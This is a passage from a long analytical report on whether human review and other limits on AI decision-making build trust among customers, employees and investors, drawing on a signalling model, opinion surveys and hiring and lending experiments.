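Any bank can say on its website that a person reviews every refusal. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can enforce it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such messages can still be informative when the sender and receiver want similar things. The messages become less informative as their interests diverge, until the receiver learns nothing from them. *The Confidence Game* (2026) traces this result to a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel.

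Investors can believe a bank that promises to check its large approvals, because the bank loses its own money if it doesn't. Ana, who wants a small loan, has less reason to believe a promise to check refusals. Wrongly refusing her costs the bank only the profit on that loan, so she needs some other reason to believe the promise.

According to the signalling argument, if faking human review costs a firm more than it gains, only firms that actually carry out human review will promise it. Stakeholders can then infer from the promise that a firm is trustworthy in this respect, and they are right to trust it more. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) derives a similar condition for AI providers that advertise their abilities. Honest and false claims can be told apart exactly when sustaining an exaggerated claim costs more than it brings in.

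Suppose a bank gains *B* = $5 million in extra business if people believe its promise of proper review. Some banks can provide that review for *r* = $2 million a year. Others, the pretenders, lack experienced officers and would have to spend more than $5 million, so they choose between faking review and making no promise. A bank that fakes its review is caught with probability *p* and then loses *L* = $40 million in fines, damages and customers.

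An honest bank gains *B* − *r*, or $3 million, from promising review and carrying it out. A pretender expects to gain *B* − *pL* from faking it. The promise distinguishes honest banks from pretenders when *r* < *B* < *pL*, because then only honest banks expect to gain from making it. Here, that requires the chance of detection, *p*, to exceed 5/40, or 12.5%.

| Chance of detection | Gain from real review | Expected gain from faking | Who makes the promise |
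|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3m | $3.8m | Every bank, and all of them fake the review |
| 10% | $3m | $1m | Honest banks, which review, and pretenders, which don't |
| 20% | $3m | −$3m | Honest banks only |

The table assumes that customers believe the promise, and at low rates of detection they shouldn't. Below 5%, the expected penalty is less than the $2 million cost of real review, so even a bank that could review properly does better by faking it. Customers who understood this would ignore the promise. Between 5% and 12.5%, the promise is worth something, but less than $5 million. At 10%, for example, the expected penalty is $4 million. If the promise loses value in proportion to the share of fakes, it will be worth $4 million once one in five of the banks making it is a fake, and no more pretenders will join them.

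In the model, stronger demand for human control makes it more tempting to fake. If stakeholders come to care twice as much about human review, being believed is worth $10 million, and the chance of detection must exceed 25% to deter faking. Small firms are also harder to deter because they have less to lose. With the value of being believed at the original $5 million, the chance of detection must exceed 50% to deter a start-up with $10 million to lose. If the start-up has only $4 million to lose, even certain detection would not deter it.

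These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *p*. It is probably low where nobody inspects the review, since Ana gets the same letter whether the officer spent ten minutes or ten seconds on her file. Detection often begins when somebody notices a mistake, so it may become less likely as the software improves, and a bank with very accurate software could fake its review for years.

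Firms and regulators can raise *p* by making review open to inspection. A bank could publish how often its officers overrule the software and let an outside auditor check the figure. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) ranks disclosure that the receiver can verify above cheap talk in messages from AI systems, and the same reasoning applies to messages from firms. Colorado's rules also work in this direction by putting the burden of proof on employers. Reputation can help because a firm that expects to deal with the same people for years has a reason to be honest now, though this does little for a mortgage applicant who borrows twice in a lifetime.

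### Control in place of trust

A limit may work by lowering the risk until the trust people already have is enough, as the model by Mayer and colleagues allows. All three arguments assume instead that a limit that works produces trust. Suppose Ana's trust in a bank is 5 on a ten-point scale and she puts the risk of applying at 7, so she stays away. The bank adds human review, the risk falls to 4, and she applies. Her trust is still 5, so if the bank later drops the review, she stays away again.

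The bank may not mind, since it has her business in the meantime. But it should not expect her to let its software do things the limit doesn't cover, such as manage her pension.

Experiments on procedure suggest that trust can also substitute for safeguards. Lind and Kees van den Bos have proposed that people pay attention to procedure because they are uncertain about an authority's motives. MacCoun reports laboratory studies in which having a say mattered less to participants who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, even when they knew it was not. If this carries over to AI, a published limit will build the most trust for a firm that people know little about. A well-liked firm has less to gain from one, and a notorious firm may gain no trust at all.

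Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, gives the best reason to think that control and trust can grow together. Laux draws on a paradox that the sociologist Piotr Sztompka saw in democracy. Democracies hold regular elections, divide powers and let citizens sue the state on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or corrupt, yet these protections make it safe enough for citizens to trust officials they have never met.

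For AI, this means distrusting the human overseer as well as the software. Overseers may lack the skill to spot a bad output, or may have reasons not to look, such as boredom, a quota or an auditor's wish to be hired again. Laux proposes six principles in response. An institution should justify its oversight, ideally with tests showing that it works, and be open about how it operates. Auditors should rotate, groups should make some decisions, and every overseeing body should be subject to checks by another. People harmed by poor oversight should be able to appeal or go to court.

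The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture, but they may leave just as they have learned how the system works. Groups can correct their members' errors or amplify them. Laux wrote mainly about public institutions, and the analogy is weaker for a company. Ana cannot vote out the bank's head of lending, and the bank chooses which of the six principles to adopt unless the law prescribes them.

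Laux claims only that these principles would directly make oversight more trustworthy, and might then inspire justified trust. This claim is more modest and more plausible than what advisers tell their clients. It also allows that a good limit may not change trust. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) goes further and treats some distrust as a necessary part of using AI in a way that respects people's autonomy. On that view, a bank that teaches its customers to question its software has not failed if their trust scores fall.

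### What a limit suggests about the software

A customer who learns that a bank won't let its software refuse loans may wonder what is wrong with the software, since the bank knows more about it than she does and firms seldom pay for precautions they consider pointless.

How much a limit should change a customer's view of a system's reliability depends on which firms adopt limits. Suppose she thinks that half of all banks' lending systems are unreliable, and that 90% of banks with an unreliable system add human review, compared with 60% of banks with a reliable one. When she sees that a bank has added review, she should raise her estimate of the chance that its system is unreliable from 50% to 60%. She may still prefer that bank if she expects its officers to catch most of the errors.

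The inference reverses under different assumptions. If careful banks both build better systems and add review, then review is a good sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that job seekers may reason this way, taking the offer of an appeal as evidence that a system performs better than its stated error rate. We cannot predict from theory alone which inference people will draw. Theory does imply that the effect should disappear when the law requires every bank to add review, because people cannot then tell from the presence of review which banks need it. For the same reason, a compulsory limit is not evidence that a bank is more honest than its competitors.

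### One limit, several stakeholders

A firm has to keep the confidence of several groups at once. In *Foundations of Organizational Trust*, Pirson and Malhotra (2011) surveyed 1,298 employees, customers, investors and suppliers of four organisations (a Swiss manufacturer, a German logistics company, a consulting firm and a Swiss public university) about what they based their trust on. The researchers expected the answers to depend on how deep a person's relationship with the organisation was and on whether that person was inside or outside it.

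*What Matters to Whom?* (Pirson and Malhotra, 2007), an earlier version of the study, gives the detailed results. The numbers below show how strongly each perception predicted a group's trust when the other perceptions were held constant. A dash means the study found no clear relationship.

| Perception of the organisation | Employees | Customers | Investors | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
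| Shared values | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Benevolence | 0.10 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Reliability | 0.22 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Managerial competence | 0.16 | – | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Technical competence | – | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Transparency | – | – | – | – |

Integrity and shared values mattered to everyone. Customers also cared about technical competence, employees about how well managers ran the organisation, and investors and suppliers about both. The result for transparency, in the last row, is the most surprising because firms that publish their AI rules usually cite transparency as the reason. Pirson and Malhotra suggest that people may not need transparency once they have formed a view of an organisation's integrity and competence. Transparency could still matter indirectly by helping them form that view.

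The study is clearly limited as evidence about AI because it asked about organisations in general. It also measured perceptions and trust in the same questionnaire, so it cannot show that one caused the other. In most of the organisations, only about one employee in ten responded, and the study left out regulators, job applicants and the public. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a single message will work for everyone. *Unconventional Insights for Managing Stakeholder Trust*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers about the same research, warned that some efforts to build trust may destroy it.

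Suppose Ana's bank announces that a loan officer will make every refusal. Applicants may see this as benevolence. Loan officers may see that management values their judgment, or suspect that it wants someone to blame. Investors see a cost of $2 million a year and may ask why the bank bought software that it can't use. A car dealer who relies on the bank for instant decisions now has customers waiting two days, and some of them leave. To the dealer, the bank has become less reliable, even if every review is excellent.

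The conflict is sharper when a buyer wants to do what a limit forbids. The US government's dispute with Anthropic was partly about human control of weapons, and the military buyer saw the supplier's limits as a risk. Explaining a limit more clearly won't satisfy a buyer who already understands it and objects to it.

### What the evidence can test

Each of these arguments rules something out, so studies of real and hypothetical choices can count against it.

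| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People value procedure for correcting errors | Review and appeals matter more as errors increase | Their value stays the same at every error rate |
| People value procedure for the respect it shows | Being heard raises trust even when it can't change the result | Silent approval by an official works just as well |
| A named person provides accountability | Naming someone with real authority raises trust | A promise of compensation, with no person named, does as much |
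| A costly promise reveals honest firms | People trust promises that outsiders check more than unchecked ones | Checking makes no difference |
| Control replaces trust | The firm loses the business it gained when it drops the limit | Trust outlasts the limit, or spreads to matters it never covered |
| A limit is a warning about the software | Voluntary limits lower confidence in the software more than compulsory ones | Both kinds have the same effect |
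| Stakeholders look for different things | One limit raises trust in some groups and lowers it in others | All groups react alike |

A firm could do well on these tests even if its reviewers approved everything, so the test of signalling is especially important. If an unchecked promise raises trust as much as a checked one, a firm that fakes its review gains as much trust as one that pays for a real review, and saves the $2 million.

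## Surveys of the public, customers, employees and investors

Pollsters mostly ask people what they want, and hardly anyone wants AI to make the final decision when the stakes are high. It is less clear how many people would be satisfied if a human made it instead, or whether a firm that promised this would gain their trust. Pollsters seldom test whether people trust a promise more when it has been checked.

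### Who should make the final call

The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by researchers at Rutgers University in New Jersey, covers human control of high-stakes decisions most directly. Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, the researchers surveyed 5,154 American adults online about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call on these decisions without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all. Another 34% would let AI assist in hiring without making the final call, and 26% would allow this for parole.

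The share of people who want no AI matters most to a firm. In hiring, 34% of people say they accept software that ranks applicants if a manager makes the choice, while around half want no software in the process. People in the latter group may still prefer this arrangement to full automation, but the figures record only their first choice.

Views on letting AI make final decisions seem to have changed little while use of AI grew. The share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. The project's previous wave included 1,728 New Jersey residents, according to Rutgers. ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J., and strong support* (2025) reports that 7% to 9% of New Jerseyans would let AI make the final decision in the same five areas. Support was therefore already low in New Jersey, though one state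 is only a rough guide to the country.

British respondents were also uneasy, though fewer of them insisted on a human. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents, conducted between 25 October and 24 November 2024, in which 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. Respondents were then told that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than a human but cannot always explain their decisions. In response, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, 37% thought humans rather than computers should decide, and 8% put accuracy ahead of explanation. At least 26% were therefore uncomfortable with AI decisions but did not choose the answer that reserved them for humans.

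People can rate every safeguard as important if they don't have to choose between them. Just Capital, a research organisation that ranks companies on their conduct, addressed this in a survey on 12–16 March 2026 by making 2,012 American adults choose between priorities, using a method called maximum-difference scaling (MaxDiff). In a typical MaxDiff survey, respondents see a few statements at a time and pick the most and least important. For example, a screen might list keeping humans in charge, protecting personal data, curing diseases and limiting environmental damage. Someone who picks the first as most important and the last as least important has ranked five of the six possible pairs. After respondents complete many such screens, researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much weight people give each statement.

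Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports that people ranked keeping humans in charge among their top three priorities, along with preventing harm, deception and manipulation, and protecting personal data. Job disruption and environmental effects ranked lower. This is better evidence than a rating scale would give, since people had to put some concerns below others. But a ranking shows only relative importance, and "keeping humans in charge" could mean anything from requiring a loan officer's signature to preventing AI from escaping human control. Just Capital concludes that people will be more likely to trust companies that demonstrate such safeguards, which may be true, but the exercise didn't measure trust.

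### Where people draw the line

Most Americans accept a role for AI in some serious matters but not in others. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults on 9–15 June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. In the survey, 70% said AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61% said the same about identifying suspects in a crime. But 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith, and about two-thirds wanted none in judging whether two people could fall in love. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) adds that 60% opposed any role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country.

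Lawmakers rank these uses of AI differently from the public. The EU's AI Act lists law enforcement, where a mistaken identification could jail an innocent person, among its high-risk areas, but matchmaking is on none of its lists. Many people seem to object to AI in matters they consider personal, regardless of how much harm it could do. Pew's wording may explain some of the difference, since a small role for AI in identifying suspects still leaves a detective plenty of room to decide.

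Opinion on lending is closer to the middle. Respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute survey saw more benefit than cause for concern in software that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. Some 58% thought it would be faster and easier, and 44% thought it would be less likely to discriminate. But 59% worried that it would not account for differences between individuals, as when Ana's parental leave was treated as unemployment, and 57% worried about relying on it over professional judgment. Only 24% had heard of such software before, so most were judging something they had just learned about. People on lower incomes saw less net benefit across the various uses of AI, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and other differences. A lender's average customer may therefore be less concerned about the software than the applicants it is most likely to refuse.

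### What people say would reassure them

The Ada Lovelace Institute also asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI, and let them choose several answers. The most common choice was laws and regulation, at 72%, up from 62% two years earlier. Another 65% chose the ability to appeal against AI decisions, and 61% chose information about how the system reached a decision. NatCen, the research centre whose panel took the survey, describes the appeal as one to a human.

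Most Americans also want firms to tell them when AI is involved. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 76% said companies should disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and the same share wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. For financial firms, Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) found that 74% strongly agreed that they wanted to know when AI was involved, and 75% were concerned about bias.

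*As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm EY, reports a survey of 18,152 people in 23 markets. Seven in ten agreed that human oversight remains essential. Only 48% trusted organisations to follow their own AI principles, while 67% said they would trust AI more if an independent group reviewed it for safety and fairness. TechRound reports that in later British polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. The signalling argument predicts this preference for outside checks, but these findings support it only weakly. EY asked people to predict their own reaction to a review, and few people would say that a safety check would lower their trust.

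Just Capital also asked directly whether a limit would raise trust, though the limit was on developing AI rather than on what AI may decide. In its survey of 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026, *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, 72% supported pausing or slowing development so that developers could evaluate each model more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. At least 17% therefore supported the limit without expecting it to increase their trust. Among people who use AI every day, 78% supported the limit and 72% said a slowdown would increase their trust.

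Wanting more control over AI for oneself is also different from wanting a firm's employee to have it. In Pew's 2025 survey, about six in ten people wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026) reports that, among 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June 2026, 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a doctor or other provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more. A hospital could have a doctor check every AI output and still leave those patients without a say. They might prefer the right to refuse the software, which would place different demands on the hospital.

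### Employees

Employees have a stake in their firm's AI and are often put in charge of it. The largest survey of them is the University of Melbourne's 47-country study with KPMG, which ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025 (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). It found that 53% of employees were willing to trust AI at work, ranging from 31% in Japan to 81% in India and Nigeria. For managerial decisions, employees preferred humans and AI to work together.

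Employees' trust in AI has fallen as their use of it has grown. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while their average trust score fell from 4.5 to 4.3. The researchers suggest that people encountered errors and adjusted their expectations. If so, the drop was healthy, because it brought trust closer to the level that the systems' performance justified.

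Two-thirds (66%) of the same employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, although this includes 24% who had done so only rarely. Someone who does this with their own report might also do it with a customer's file. The survey did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to check how a firm's reviewers work before counting them as a safeguard.

Company rules did not reliably prevent misuse either. Employees reported breaches, such as uploading sensitive company information to a public AI tool, most often where their organisation had banned generative AI (67%), less often where it had a policy on its use (56%), and least often where it had neither (33%). Gillespie and colleagues infer that outright bans may be ineffective. The figures don't show that bans cause misuse, because firms may have introduced bans when staff were already leaking data, and employees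 can hardly report breaking a policy that doesn't exist.

### Investors, and groups that pollsters miss

Evidence on investors is thin. For *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), Just Capital surveyed about 100 institutional investors and analysts on 21–24 April 2026. Safety and security was their most common concern, at 62%, and 56% thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI investment, excluding infrastructure, on safety. The report does not show whether investors want humans to make high-stakes decisions or would pay for it. An investor could want a large safety budget and still object to a bank spending $2 million a year on loan officers.

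The sample is also too small to track changes of opinion. Investors' concern about safety rose from 50% to 62% between January and April, and Just Capital links the rise to events such as Anthropic's announcement of a model that it considered too dangerous to release. But if both rounds had randomly sampled about 100 investors, the 95% margin of error on the change would be about 14 points, so the 12-point rise could be due to chance.

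Pollsters have paid even less attention to regulators, although advisers often promise clients that they will win regulators' confidence. They also seldom seek out people who have been refused a loan or a job by an AI system, who are hard to find partly because many don't know that software was involved. Surveys of the public ask everyone to imagine being in that position, and a homeowner with a secure job may not imagine it accurately.

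### How wording changes the answer

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, commissioned a poll during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026. These are three of the results in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

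| Statement | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit the uses of their products, even against the government's wishes | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses of their technology, including by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | 53% | 58% | 43% |

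Support for company limits was 14 points lower when the question named specific uses. It was 22 points lower among Republicans and 15 points lower among Democrats, although ITIF describes Democratic support as "largely steady". ITIF attributes the difference to the more specific question, but the questions also differed in other ways. The third statement concerned what companies should be allowed to do, not what their responsibility was. Respondents could also choose an alternative saying that companies should have to give the military full access to ensure national security, and 29% did. Some people who like limits in general may have changed their minds once they saw that a limit might weaken national security.

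The two parties agreed almost exactly that a human should decide on lethal force, but not on whether a company may insist on its own limits. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% chose AI companies, 14% chose the military, and a quarter weren't sure. A firm therefore claims too much if it cites public support for human control as support for its own rules. Opinions on the dispute may also have been weakly held, because 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

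A specific example can also make people more willing to accept AI. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 American adults to record spoken answers between 23 March and 3 April 2026. Voters leaned against AI in warfare when asked about it in general, but more supported than opposed a particular case in which AI processed targeting data in Iran. They also distinguished between AI that analyses and AI that decides. The general question may have made voters think of a machine that chooses whom to kill, which the example ruled out.

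### What people say and what they use

In the six months before EY's survey, 16% of respondents had used AI that acts on their behalf without human intervention. Eleven percent had let AI manage finances and carry out banking tasks, 10% had let it buy products, and 9% had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. EY says people report distrusting AI but use it anyway.

In EY's figures, 70% call human oversight essential and 16% let AI act alone, but these could be entirely different people, so the figures don't establish that people are contradicting themselves. Views and behaviour on money were fairly close, with 14% saying they would prefer AI to make investment decisions for them autonomously and 11% already letting it do their banking. Another 53% preferred AI as an assistant for investment decisions, and 33% would not use it for them at all.

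The gap between use and trust is clearer among heavy users. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults on 27–30 May 2026, in which 58% of daily users had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Morning Consult's president, Kyle Dropp, said that Americans were using AI for health, money and legal decisions although their trust had not caught up. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, nearly the same as the 50% among all Americans.

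People may rely on AI they don't trust because it is quick and free and the alternative is a three-week wait for an appointment. They have also chosen to use it, can often check the result, and can stop using it. A loan applicant doesn't choose the software that scores her application. She could consistently let an AI agent do her weekly shopping and object when a bank's AI refuses her a loan, so the bank would be wrong to take her shopping habits as consent to automated refusals.

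People's use of AI shows that some of the limits they state in surveys are less firm than they sound. YouGov found that 72% of Britons would never trust AI to act for them without their approving each action, but it is easy to rule out something one hasn't tried. If convenient agents spread, some of these people will probably stop approving each purchase, as many have stopped reading terms and conditions. Surveys can't show how many will, or whether people will also stop approving decisions about mortgages and medical treatment.

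### Who answers, and what they are asked to imagine

The surveys differ in how they found their respondents, which affects how far their figures apply to everyone else.

| Survey | Respondents | Dates | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,023 US adults | June 2025 | Panel drawn from a random sample of addresses |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK residents | October–November 2024 | Panel drawn at random |
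| Rutgers | 5,154 US adults | July–August 2026 | Online non-probability sample with quotas |
| Just Capital | 2,012 US adults | March 2026 | Online non-probability sample |
| Gillespie and colleagues | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | November 2024–January 2025 | Online research panels |
| EY | 18,152 people in 23 markets | 2026 edition | Stratified sample with quotas in each market |

In a random sample, nearly everyone has a known chance of selection, so pollsters can calculate how far the result might be off by chance. For a random sample of 5,154 people, that margin would be about 1.4 percentage points either way. The calculation doesn't apply to a non-probability sample, in which people have typically signed up to take surveys. Rutgers used quotas and weighting to match the population on age, education, internet use and other traits, but people who join online panels may still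 be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

Such a bias would have to be enormous to turn "fewer than one in ten" into a majority, so Rutgers' finding about who makes the final decision is fairly safe. It could more easily change whether the share of Americans who want no AI in these decisions is just above or just below half. International averages need more caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the Melbourne study's Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated. EY weights each market equally, so Denmark counts as much as India in its 16% average. Just Capital's quarterly survey of the public excluded the roughly one in five adults who neither used AI nor had any interest in it, and so left out many of the people most likely to reject it.

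Even a survey with a perfect sample could not show whether promising human review increases trust. Every respondent might call human review essential, yet a bank that announced it might gain no trust. Customers might not notice or believe the announcement, or they might have already assumed that a loan officer reads every refusal. Measuring the effect requires an experiment that tells only some people about the loan officer and compares their trust with everyone else's.

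## Experiments with hypothetical choices

The simplest experiment of this kind uses a vignette, a short description of a decision. Researchers might write two versions of a story in which a bank refuses Ana a loan, changing only one sentence. Half the participants, picked at random, read that software made the decision alone, and the other half read that a loan officer made it after seeing the software's recommendation. Everyone then rates how fair the process was, or how much they trust the bank. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in age, income and opinion of banks. If their average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the changed sentence.

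Unlike this kind of vignette, a conjoint experiment shows how much the loan officer matters compared with other things Ana cares about, such as the software's accuracy, because it varies several features at once. Participants see two systems side by side, each with features drawn at random, and pick one. Suppose people pick 60% of the systems in which a human decides and 32% of those in which AI decides alone. A computer drew each feature separately, so both kinds of system have about the same mix of error rates, appeals and so on, and the human must account for the 28-point difference. Researchers call this difference an average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability that people choose a system when one version of a feature replaces another, averaged over the other features and all the participants.

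### What job seekers chose

Those percentages come from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 1,919 American job seekers each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair that they would prefer for their own application. The systems varied in six features: who decides, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, and whether it offers an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after a rejection (an appeal) and an independent audit for bias. Together these make 144 possible systems.

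| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance that people choose it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI makes suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| A human decides after AI screens applicants, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |
| Appeal to a human | +15.6 points |
| Option of a human from the start | +12.9 points |
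| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 points |

Having a human decide mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The audit mattered least. Most people in EY's survey said that an independent review would raise their trust, but a review can do that and still matter less than having a human decide. The audit also doesn't test the signalling argument, because it looked for bias between groups of applicants and nobody checked whether the human reviewers did their job.

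The second row describes the employer with 600 applicants, whose software rejected 450 of them before the manager saw any applications. Job seekers valued this arrangement nine-tenths as much as one in which a human makes every decision. The gap did not widen as errors increased, even though wrongly rejected applicants have the most to gain from a person reading their files. Participants may not have noticed that the human would never see the rejected applications, or they may have cared mainly that a human made the final hiring decision. Either way, an employer can get most of the benefit from the cheaper arrangement, even though it does not help the 450 rejected applicants.

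### One choice worked through

Wang and colleagues print one of the pairs that participants could see. The last column uses the effects above to show how far each difference favours System B.

| Feature | System A | System B | Points in B's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | Human, after AI suggestions | +28.7 |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 10% | 30% | −28.5 |
| Explanation | None | Meaningful | +12.8 |
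| Human from the start | Available | Available | 0 |
| Appeal to a human | Available | Available | 0 |
| Bias audit | Not available | Not available | 0 |
| Total | | | +13.0 |

About 63% of job seekers would choose System B, assuming that they split evenly between equally attractive systems and that the effects are additive. Without the explanation, the two systems would be nearly tied. Yet System B wrongly rejects 30 of every 100 qualified applicants, compared with 10 for System A.

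These effects average over how strongly people feel as well as what they prefer, so they don't show that the average applicant would accept 20 extra wrongful rejections in return for a human decision-maker. Suppose that 40 people in every 100 strongly prefer a human, whose presence raises their chance of choosing a system by 50 percentage points. The other 60 mildly prefer software, and a human lowers their chance by 10 points. The average effect is 14 points in favour of a human, although most people prefer software. This probably didn't happen here, since 77% of the participants chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, but eight choices are too few to measure any one person's preferences well.

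The effects also can't keep adding up. The best possible system differs from the worst on all six features, and the effects of those differences total 105 percentage points. Added to an even split, that would mean 155% of people choose the better system. So a feature must count for less when one system is already far ahead.

The figures also depend on the options participants were shown. No participant saw a system that wrongly rejected 1% of qualified applicants, or one that wrongly rejected 60%. Appeals had no drawbacks in the experiment, whereas a real appeal might take weeks, by which time someone else could have the job. Participants had to choose one of the two systems even if they would have refused both.

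### Whether appeals matter more as errors rise

If people value appeals only for correcting errors, an appeal should be worth about three times as much when a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as when it rejects 10%. Wang and colleagues could test this because they varied appeals and error rates separately. At a 10% error rate, offering an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points, so under this assumption the increase at 30% should be about 45 points.

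It hardly changed. But failing to find a significant increase is weak evidence that there was none, since a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real one. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes there was a meaningful change unless the data rule it out. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of less than 5 points in either direction would be negligible. They then ran one test to rule out a rise of 5 points or more and another to rule out a fall of that size, each with a 5% risk of a false result. A feature passes both if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

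| Feature | Effect when 10% are wrongly rejected | Change when 30% are | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a human | 15.0 | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 |
| Human from the start | 12.2 | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| Bias audit | 6.6 | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 |
| Human involvement in the decision | 28.6 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 |

The appeal passed the test easily, since the top of its interval is a rise of 2.2 points, far below 30. Human involvement failed the test, but its effect fell as errors rose, the opposite of what the error-correction account predicts. A different statistical model shows no clear fall, so the drop may mean little.

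Participants took the error rate into account, choosing 64% of the systems with the lowest rate, 50% of those in the middle and 36% of those with the highest, so inattention to it doesn't explain the results. A more plausible explanation is that they considered each row of the table separately, because working out how many people an appeal would rescue takes more effort than preferring fewer errors. This could hide a real concern with correcting errors, as could doubts about whether appeals work in such an unreliable system. The experiment is therefore evidence against a simple account in which people expect appeals to work and value them by the number of mistakes they fix, but it doesn't establish that people value appeals as a sign of respect.

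Within the range of accuracy tested in the hiring experiment, an employer that improved its software could not expect applicants to care less about losing their right to appeal. Appeals might still lose value when software is nearly perfect, since every system in the experiment wrongly rejected at least 10%. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Nussberger and others in which people wanted to understand AI decisions at every level of accuracy, but rated this as less important when the system was more accurate.

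### A human who decides and a human who supervises

In other experiments, human involvement had a much smaller effect or none. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. Some read that the process was fully automated, and others read that a bank employee checked the decision whenever the software's confidence was low. The employee made no detectable difference to how fair people thought the procedure was, and in a further analysis, the data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. In exploratory results, participants rated the process with an employee as slightly less consistent and more biased.

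The employee in this experiment supervised the software but did not decide every case. Kim could have received a confident refusal that nobody at the bank had read, so it isn't surprising that participants gave the bank little credit for this supervision. Many still wanted more human involvement, and 13 of the 267 wrote that a human should always make the final decision.

Two years later, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues tested a different division of labour in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025). Their 223 participants read about a city that used AI to find homes whose owners were illegally renting them to tourists. In one version, the AI automatically sent the owner a warning letter. In the other, it only flagged the property, and a civil servant weighed the evidence and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability,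 benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' model.

The civil servant improved all three ratings, and the process seemed fairer by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. But people still didn't see the city as benevolent. On a scale from −3 to +3, its average benevolence rating was −1.68 with AI alone and −0.49 with the civil servant. The researchers suggest that this experiment, unlike the earlier one, found an effect because the human now made the decision. This is plausible and fits the large effect in the hiring experiment, but it isn't proven, because they had also changed the topic and the questions. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to read about a human who decides or one who supervises, with everything else the same.

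Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, came closer to running that test. They asked 1,598 Americans about three government tasks: predicting where violent crime will happen, admitting pupils to schools, and matching refugees with towns where they are likely to find work. Each participant read about one of four arrangements, then rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

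| Who decides | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human, without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who always makes their own analysis as well as using the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

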